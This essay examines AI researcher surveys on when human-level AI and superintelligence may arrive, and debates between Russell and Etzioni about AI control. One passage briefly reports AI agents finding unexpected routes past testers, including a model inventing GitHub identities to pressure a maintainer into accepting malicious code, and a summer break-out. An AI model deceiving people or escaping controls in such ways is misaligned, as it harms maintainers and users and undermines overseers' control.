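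The poll does complicate one claim in Russell's article. He quoted a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. Yet 20 of the 80 fellows had answered "never" earlier that year. They answered anonymously, and "never" need not mean "impossible", but the opinion was evidently more common in private than it seemed.

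Russell still doubts that AGI is close and still thinks it could be catastrophic. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75%. He hoped that a crash would give the world "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology towards safe systems, but he still expected AGI to arrive eventually. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 podcast, he thought that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that making existing systems larger would not be enough.

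That same month, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction. In an interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It is time to get rid of the CEO", 2026), he argued that nobody should build AGI until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. By June he was warning that humanity was losing control of the technology (*KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit*, 2026). Russell may well be wrong about the missing breakthroughs, given how fast AI has moved during 2026. But his worry never depended on an early date, so a later one would not remove it.

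Etzioni has moved further, though early in 2026 he still sounded much as he had in 2016. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he called AI agents "power tools, but still tools" and disagreed with Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's description of AI as a new digital species. He said an agent could save him an hour and a half on one task and then produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He said reliable AI was "still a ways off" and gave no date for AGI or superintelligence.

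He was much more alarmed in an August 2026 article in GeekWire, where he argued that anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong, and that more can go wrong as it becomes more capable. His examples included a weapon that lengthens its own target list and a warehouse robot that treats a person as an obstruction. "None of this requires superintelligence", he wrote. It requires only a goal, a score and a boundary with a hole in it. This view is hard to reconcile with his calculator comparison of 2014, and it makes the poll even less relevant to the danger. If AI can do serious harm before it becomes superintelligent, the date superintelligence arrives doesn't show when the harm will start.

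Etzioni and Russell now disagree mainly about control. Etzioni does not trust training to give AI good values. He calculated that a model that behaved properly 99.9% of the time would still commit thousands of violations a day across millions of tasks. He prefers "bounded autonomy", which means using software outside an agent's control to limit what the agent can reach, much as a circuit breaker protects a house whatever caused the surge. Russell had argued in 2019 that switching off a superintelligent machine would not work, because the machine would foresee the attempt and know that it could not achieve its objective once off. Etzioni answers that such objections, in their extreme form, assume that AI is omnipotent.

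Bounded autonomy seems sensible for the systems of 2026, and it would have prevented at least some of that summer's break-ins. Whether it would work against a superintelligent machine is less clear. Unlike a power surge, which does not look for a way around the breaker, the agents under evaluation found routes that their testers had not expected. In one case, a model invented identities on the software site GitHub to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but Etzioni reports the UK AI Security Institute's view that the attempt came close to succeeding and that stopping it depended on human vigilance.

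In October 2026, Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Etzioni on AI* about his debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, one of the authors he had criticised in the canaries article. They disagreed over whether OpenAI's break-out that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should get only the access it needs.

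## Did other expert surveys of the time disagree?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that had asked AI researchers about human-level machines, the oldest from 1972. Every combined forecast in those surveys fell after 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050.

Two of these surveys matter most for judging Etzioni's. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012–13, which supplied the figures in Bostrom's book that Etzioni attacked. Grace and colleagues ran the other in May and June 2016, about two months after the fellows had answered. Both asked mainly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which should arrive before superintelligence, so comparing their dates with the fellows' answers requires a conversion. After a rough conversion, the three groups look much closer together than Etzioni's article suggested.

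### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in a short online form. They defined HLMI as a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person, and asked by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* gives the results for each group. The last three columns show median years.

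| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Hundred most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
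| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 both overall and in the AGI group, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. For a reader who distrusts people committed to building AGI, 2050 is the better estimate to use.

Etzioni's complaint about the Greek researchers is weaker. They gave only 26 answers, and their median year for a 50% chance was ten years later than the overall median, so leaving them out would, if anything, have made Bostrom's central date earlier. The paper also includes the response rates and the full questionnaire, which Etzioni had found missing from the book.

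The mean dates are much later than the medians because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean for a 50% chance to 2081. In response to the definition of HLMI, one expert wrote that they could not say what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions.

Müller and Bostrom also worried that sceptics had stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether other non-respondents held similar views, they picked 28 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal e-mail. Only three answered. The two from the group of most-cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference gave a later one. Etzioni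 might not have learned much more by pressing the fellows who had not replied to him in the same way.

Müller and Bostrom then asked everyone to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The paper's summary, that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, relies on the 75% estimate.

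### Two claims by Dafoe and Russell

Dafoe and Russell made two claims about these data in their reply to Etzioni. One was that more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. This is correct, since the overall median date was 2040 and 25 years after the survey is 2037 or 2038. Most of the most-cited authors chose even later dates.

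The paper gives only each group's average probability for each outcome, so it neither confirms nor refutes their other claim, that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Most-cited authors | AGI group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 25% | 28% |
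| More or less neutral | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% | 24% | 18% |

The 29 most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined average of 21%. That average doesn't show how many of them passed the 15% mark. All of them would have if each had answered 21%, but only three would have if those three had answered 82% and the other 26 had answered 14%. The paper directs readers to the PT-AI conferences' website for the individual answers, and Dafoe and Russell may have counted them there.

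The claim is at least plausible. When Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, the median answers were 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, which add up to 15%. Medians do not strictly add, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other, but it would be surprising if far fewer than half of those researchers gave the two outcomes a combined probability of 15% or more.

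### The 2016 researcher survey

Grace and colleagues chose their experts by recent publication instead of reputation. They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They offered payment and did not mention the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI would not be more likely to reply.

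Those who replied were somewhat less established than those who did not. They averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years in a sample of the others. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. Only 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and a third had thought about it little or very little. Nobody asked the fellows how much they had thought about the question.

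The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define each respondent's curve, instead of averaging the curves, and got 2058 rather than 2061. The choice of method makes little difference here, because a few years is small compared with how much the respondents disagreed.

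The 2061 date is 21 years later than the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's survey, even though AI had advanced quickly in between. Part of the reason must be the stricter definition of HLMI, which now required machines to beat people at every task. A 2017 review on the blog Slate Star Codex suggested that the gap arose mainly because Müller and Bostrom had included people from less mainstream parts of the field. The most-cited authors in their survey had given 2050, which accounts for about half of the gap. Both explanations are probably right.

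Walsh also found that experts typically expected human-level performance decades later than non-experts did. His results, published in 2017, after Etzioni's survey, give some support to the contrast Etzioni drew between researchers' opinions and newspaper headlines.

### Automating every task and automating every job

Some of the researchers answered a different question, about the full automation of labor (FAOL). This is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of FAOL within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, around 2138.

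That forecast makes little sense next to the one for HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 77 years later. Some of the raw answers on AI Impacts' results page show an even starker contrast. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 0.01% chance.

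Before the FAOL question, respondents were asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs first may have made full automation seem further off. In a later paper, Grace and colleagues add that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They do not know which explanation is right. The gap was still more than sixty years when they repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

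The reviewer at Slate Star Codex noticed that researchers expected their own job to be automated later than any other occupation on the list. He suspected that they understood the difficulties of AI research in detail but thought writing a bestseller just meant being good with words. If he was right, people give earlier dates when a question is vague, because they overlook the difficulties. Etzioni's question was very broad, but it mentioned wisdom and social skill, which might have reminded respondents of some difficulties.

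### Asking for a year or for a probability

The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was framed. Half were asked for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities framing). The others were asked for the probability that HLMI would exist within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing).

The two framings produced different answers, although both ask for points on the same curve. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for its chance of arriving within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The fixed-years framing produced later forecasts for nearly all the tasks and occupations in the survey. A statistical analysis by Grace and colleagues, which allowed for differences such as region and seniority, implies that asking for years instead of probabilities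 shortened the forecast time to HLMI by about 29%. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect, 57%, among the researchers they surveyed in 2019.

Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Etzioni's question fits neither exactly, but its fixed periods of 10 and 25 years make it seem closer to the fixed-years framing. The fellows may therefore have chosen later dates than they would have under the other framing, though no one has tested this.

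The wording and the background of the respondents together moved the median year by well over a century.

| Question and respondents | Years until a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, first degree in Asia | 30 | 2046 |
| HLMI, all respondents | 45 | 2061 |
| HLMI, first degree in North America | 74 | 2090 |
| FAOL, first degree in Asia | 104 | 2120 |
| FAOL, all respondents | 122 | 2138 |
| FAOL, first degree in North America | 169 | 2185 |

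The gap between Asia and North America also appears between China and the United States. Respondents who had studied in China gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 28 years, and those who had studied in the United States gave it a 50% chance within 76. Yet the two regions made similar forecasts for truck drivers, expecting machines to match them in a little over ten years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years for surgeons and by 64 years for FAOL. The researchers seem to have had similar views of current technology but very different views of the distant future, for which they had much less evidence.

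Slate Star Codex concluded that it is hard to argue that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion on this". That seems fair for the exact dates. But the survey is good evidence that researchers were uncertain and that many took early dates seriously. A few were almost sure of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

### What the researchers expected after HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked how soon HLMI would lead to machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 50% within 30 years. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given 5% and 50% for the same periods, so the two mainstream groups nearly agreed.

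The researchers took the argument for an intelligence explosion more seriously than you would expect from those numbers. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% of respondents thought this argument was likely broadly correct, and another 21% gave it about an even chance. These answers do not necessarily conflict with the 10%, because HLMI could speed up technology a great deal without producing machines vastly better than people at every profession within two years.

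The survey also shows that researchers' predicted dates are a poor guide to how worried they are. Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving only by 2061, but 70% thought Russell's argument about the danger of highly advanced AI raised a problem that was at least moderately important. Nearly half wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But only about 8% thought working on Russell's problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63% thought it was less valuable. Etzioni could have used that last figure to argue that researchers saw no urgency, and it would have been much better evidence than his own poll.

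### Putting the surveys on one scale

Etzioni's 25-year boundary falls in 2041. To estimate how likely the researchers of 2016 thought superintelligence was by then, we can work out the chance of HLMI by 2041 and allow for the time between HLMI and superintelligence.

Grace and colleagues described each person's forecast with a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years is

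*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) · *θ*^*k*)

where Γ is the gamma function, and the denominator makes the total probability equal 100%. A single curve with *k* = 1.23 and *θ* = 49 years passes through both points of the combined forecast, 10% after nine years and 50% after 45. It gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years.

Most of that 30% does not lead to superintelligence by 2041, because HLMI could arrive too late. Suppose the chance of superintelligence rises linearly from zero to 10% in the first two years after HLMI, and then linearly to 50% at 30 years. If HLMI arrived in the middle of the first five-year period, 22.5 years would remain, which gives a 39% chance of superintelligence by 2041. The same calculation applies to each later period.

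| HLMI arrives | Chance | Years left, from the middle of the period | Chance of superintelligence in that time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–21 | 5.1% | 22.5 | 39% | 2.0% |
| 2021–26 | 6.2% | 17.5 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 2026–31 | 6.3% | 12.5 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2031–36 | 6.2% | 7.5 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 2036–41 | 5.9% | 2.5 | 11% | 0.6% |
| Total | 29.7% | | | 7.3% |

The researchers' answers therefore imply roughly a 7% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and, by the same method, a 1% to 2% chance by 2026. That fits the fellows' answers, since someone who saw a 2% chance of superintelligence within ten years would not have chosen that period as their answer.

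The next table repeats the calculation with other figures from the two surveys. It uses straight lines between the published points for HLMI, except in the rows for the combined forecasts, which use gamma curves. The rows for 2012–13 use that survey's estimates of the time from HLMI to superintelligence.

| Source of the dates | HLMI or FAOL by 2041 | Superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 survey, all respondents | 51% | 17% |
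| 2012–13 survey, most-cited authors | 36% | 8% |
| 2016 survey, combined HLMI forecast | 30% | 7% |
| 2016 survey, HLMI, fixed-probabilities medians | 26% | 5% |
| 2016 survey, HLMI, fixed-years medians | 15% | 3% |
| 2016 survey, combined FAOL forecast | 12% | 3% |

All these results are rough. The biggest assumption is that the time from HLMI to superintelligence does not depend on when HLMI arrives. If people who expected HLMI early also expected superintelligence to follow quickly, the average chance by 2041 would be higher than 7%. The straight lines matter less, although a smooth curve through the same two points would raise the result to nearly 9%. The calculation also combines an average forecast for HLMI with median answers about what follows it.

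The differences in definition should have the opposite effect. In the 2016 survey, a machine counted as vastly better than humans if it was vastly cheaper, even if it wasn't vastly more capable. Bostrom's superintelligence has to be far more capable, so it should take longer to arrive. Müller and Bostrom's respondents considered weaker versions of both HLMI and superintelligence, which probably explains part of their higher figures.

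Another limitation is that the gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. This mainly distorts the forecast for the distant future and should not change the 2041 estimate much. But we cannot tell from the combined forecast whether the researchers shared the view of the 20 fellows who answered "never".

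### Why 7% is not the same as 7.5%

The 7% is an average probability, while the 7.5% is the share of fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years, so it is a coincidence that the two numbers are close.

If every fellow had given superintelligence a 7% chance of arriving by 2041, all 80 would have chosen "more than 25 years" or "never", and Etzioni would have reported that nobody expected it sooner. The share of fellows who expected it by 2041 would be sure to match the average probability they gave it only if six were certain it would arrive by then and the other 74 were certain it would not, and few people are that sure about anything so far away.

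The fellows' answers are consistent with an average chance anywhere from about 4% to 54%. That range includes the 7% from the 2016 researchers, the 8% from the most-cited authors and the 17% from all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, so Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's results were consistent with Bostrom's. But the range is wide enough to fit many different forecasts, so the agreement is weak evidence for any of the three surveys.

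### Where the three surveys agree and differ

| Survey | Who answered | Replies | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Participants in AI conferences, Greek AI researchers and most-cited authors | 170 of 549 | By what year will HLMI have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing? | Medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 of 193 | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
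| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2061 |

The typical respondent in each survey would have said that the chance of superintelligence would not reach 50% until after 2041. Even the AGI enthusiasts of 2012 did not give HLMI a 50% chance until 2040, and most of them did not expect superintelligence to follow within a year.

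The clearest difference is over "never", which a quarter of the fellows chose. Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing. Half of the most-cited authors gave superintelligence no more than a 50% chance of following within 30 years of HLMI, so some of them may well have doubted that it would ever come. But neither of the other surveys asked directly whether superintelligence would ever arrive, so Etzioni's 25% is the one result of his poll that can't be checked against them.

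## How have AI researchers answered since 2016?

Nobody seems to have asked the AAAI fellows Etzioni's question again. The best record of how researchers' views have changed is a series of surveys of machine-learning authors, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016 and repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and in the next survey, fourteen months after the 2022 one, the forecast date was 13 years earlier.

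Other teams surveyed researchers in the years between. Walsh's respondents expected the chance of the weaker kind of HLMI to reach 50% in the 2060s. In 2018 Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences, whose median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues heard from 524 of the 2,652 authors they contacted, whose combined forecast was 2060. These results are roughly in line with the 2016 survey, but they can't show a trend because each team defined its target differently. Even Zhang and colleagues, who set out to follow up the 2016 survey, reworded or altered many of its questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

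### The series from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the two 50% dates | 75 | 104 | 69 |

Some of these dates differ by a year or two from those first published. The original 2016 paper put FAOL 122 years away, which gives 2138, but Grace and colleagues use 2136 in their later comparison. They first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

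For the 2023 survey, the survey team invited about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. All respondents in 2016 and 2022 had come from two of these, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. The other four were the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

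To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The team used the same two framings as in 2016 and again combined the answers by averaging fitted curves.

Averaging matters most for the early dates. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2027, now only weeks away, but the typical researcher didn't necessarily think so. Answers of 0%, 2% and 28% from three researchers would also average 10%. The 2027 date may therefore depend heavily on a minority who expected HLMI very soon. If 2027 passes without HLMI, it will also be hard to call the forecast wrong, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance.

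The 10% date is also the only part of the HLMI forecast that was later in 2023 than in 2016. By 2023 the old date of 2025 was only two years away, and the new respondents evidently thought it too soon. But they put the 50% date 14 years earlier than the 2016 group had, so both dates moved closer to the middle of the century.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Authors at the old and new venues gave almost the same dates, so the wider choice of venues does not explain the 13-year shift. Chance is also a poor explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers among people who gave dates for fixed probabilities, using a test that discards the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up about once in 10,000 surveys.

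The 2023 survey included no question about why researchers had changed their minds. The obvious candidates are the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI also came out in 2023, so researchers may have been reacting partly to one another. Whatever the cause, the 2022 respondents had not expected it, or they would already have given earlier dates.

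The forecast waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by roughly 35%. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 37 years to 24, and for FAOL from about 142 years to 93. Researchers seem to have shortened both forecasts out of a general sense that everything was going faster, rather than working out afresh what each goal would require.

Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks had already been forecast to be less than ten years away, so the dates had less room to move. The contrast also fits the pattern of 2016, when opinions differed most about the distant future.

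The wording of the question still affected the answers more than a year of rapid progress did. In 2023, people who gave dates for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. But even 34 years was less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates doesn't depend on the wording.

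### Forecasts that moved later

Not all of the answers suggest that researchers have grown steadily more impressed by AI. Grace and colleagues compared 18 task forecasts from 2016 with the later ones and found that only three had moved to earlier dates, while 15 had moved to later dates.

Some of this probably reflects real disappointment. Forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later after 2016, and self-driving vehicles took longer than many people expected. Of the survey's four occupational forecasts, only the one for AI researchers moved earlier.

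But some of it is probably an artefact of the method. The team kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Respondents were forecasting from the day of the survey, and a gamma curve starts at zero, so the combined forecast can't give a date in the past. Suppose researchers in 2016 expected machines to manage some task in 2020, and machines did. The 2022 survey would still have produced a date after 2022, and the forecast would count as having moved later. A fair comparison would leave out the tasks that AI had already mastered, though people would have to agree on which ones those were.

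In 2023 researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks on that year's list at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a famous artist. They thought mathematics would be much harder. The preprint version of the paper by Grace and colleagues gives 22 years for AI to prove theorems that a top journal would publish and 27 years for it to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI had done both by the end of 2026.

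The oddest result of 2016, the long gap between HLMI and FAOL, also persisted, widening to 104 years in 2022 before narrowing to 69 in 2023. The team added two possible explanations to its earlier ones. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have answered about when employers would actually replace workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

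When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical" work, which includes their own. Scientists came next with 77, then healthcare practitioners with 56. This suggests that people may see difficulties most clearly in the work they know best.

In a third type of question, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Most respondents thought progress had been speeding up, so even 19 years could be too long.

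### Etzioni's question in 2023

None of the surveys asked when superintelligence will arrive, but the 2023 answers can be roughly converted into an estimate in the same way as the 2016 answers. A gamma curve with shape *k* = 1.07 and scale *θ* = 31.5 years passes through the two published points for HLMI, a 10% chance after four years and a 50% chance after 24. As in 2016, respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years of HLMI. Their median chance of this happening within 30 years of HLMI was 60%, up from 50% in 2016.

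| Forecast | Chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, by March 2041 | 30% | 7% |
| 2023 survey, by March 2041 | 39% | 9% |
| 2023 survey, within 25 years of the survey | 52% | 16% |

The last row is the closest match to Etzioni's question, and the chance it shows has more than doubled. But the chance of superintelligence by March 2041, Etzioni's boundary, rose only from 7% to 9%. Researchers in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner, but more than seven of his 25 years had already passed, which left less time for superintelligence to follow. An average researcher in late 2023 could therefore have kept the fellows' most popular answer without inconsistency.

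The calculation has the same weaknesses as the one for 2016, but they affect both years in much the same way, so the comparison between the two years is more reliable than either number.

### Worry did not follow the dates

Etzioni had inferred a lack of concern from late predicted dates. The surveys can be used to test that inference because they asked the same population about both dates and concern, and the answers did not change together.

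Researchers became more cautious between 2016 and 2022, although their forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% to 10%.

The following year, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the average probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. The share of researchers who put that probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median probability was 5% in all three surveys.

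Anyone who inferred the level of concern from the dates in 2023 would have got the direction wrong. Dates may still influence worry, since an individual who came to expect HLMI sooner might well have become more worried.

### Who answers, who pays, and what they are asked

The series has drawn a good deal of criticism, mostly about its questions on extinction, though some also applies to the predicted dates.

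Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of the 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to those that required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts.

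That is a fair description of the question about how good or bad HLMI would be. The questions about dates did not assume that HLMI will arrive, but the gamma curves do, since they cannot represent the view that it never will. Etzioni's poll at least offered "never" as an answer.

Grace answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She pointed out that the questions weren't leading half of the respondents towards extinction, since that half were first asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. The team had also tested the questions on people who talked through their thinking as they answered. The answers don't seem to come from people the survey had frightened. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

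The 15% response rate is a more serious problem for the dates. The strict bounds that give a wide but usable range for Etzioni's poll would allow almost any result here. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

Grace's team therefore looked for signs of bias where they could find them:

| Possible bias | What the team found in 2023 |
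|---|---|
| People leave when they see the questions | 95% of those who answered anything reached the end |
| People with a special interest in the subject reply more often | 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive |
| Women reply less often | They replied at about 66% of the average rate, but made up only about a tenth of those invited |
| People who took their first degree in Asia reply less often | They replied at about 84% of the average rate, and expected HLMI earlier than others |

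The last of these would make the published date slightly too late, because people educated in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were underrepresented in the survey. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put the difference between their dates and everyone else's at 11 years.

Critics also suspected that people who fear AI recognised the organisers and replied in large numbers. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, or none, and the response rates hardly differed. She admits that this was not a careful experiment. The respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines provide a better check. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

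These checks make it unlikely that activists produced the results. They are worse at detecting people like Dietterich, or like Dreyfus in the 2012–13 survey, who stay away because they think the survey is misguided. AI Impacts gave people who declined the 2024 survey a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace considered what would follow if about 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though she thought that figure was too high.

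If 10% of non-respondents were boycotters who thought HLMI had no chance of arriving this century, and the rest agreed with those who replied, the boycotters would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. Including them would move the 50% date on the gamma curve for 2023 from 2047 to about 2050. Their absence would thus matter much less than the difference between the two ways of asking the question, unless there were many more of them than anyone has suggested.

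Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the risks of advanced AI, funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the *FAQ*, Grace replied that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any donor. Much of the money, about $100,000, went to respondents in payments of $50 each to reduce bias. She argued that it would be strange to spend that much on removing a bias only to put it back to please a donor. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanted results, but it doesn't quite address the possibility that donors influence which topics get surveyed.

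The team and its critics largely agree that the numbers are unreliable. Grace and colleagues write that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting, and that answers which change so much with the wording can't be an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues, in which the public's estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. People who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, gave far lower figures, but nobody has tried this on AI researchers.

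Reanalyzing the data is another way to find out how much the results depend on the team's choices. AI Impacts has published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with open code that lets anyone repeat or change the calculations. Etzioni's poll can't be reanalyzed this way because he released only four percentages.

Grace's best argument for surveying AI researchers depends little on how accurate their forecasts are. She wrote that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI was worried about existential risk, and that if this were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. Etzioni's 2016 headline relied on the same assumption. A survey is enough to show that the assumption is false, even if the predicted dates have large errors.

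### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but took a long time to publish the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked other forum users for something more recent than the 2023 survey (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October she still described them as "coming soon".

AI Impacts has since published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the move towards earlier dates evidently continued after 2023. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its survey the year before had over a thousand more respondents.

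Even these answers are about two years old. The researchers gave them before AI agents could do a day's work on software or prove important new theorems, so the series may not reflect the field's present opinion.

### AAAI asks its members

The nearest successor to the fellows poll came from AAAI itself. In March 2025 the society published a report on the future of AI research by a panel that its president, Francesca Rossi, had set up. The panel also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses, six times as many as Etzioni had. The respondents were a broader group than the fellows. About two thirds worked in universities, and about half were in North America.

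The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

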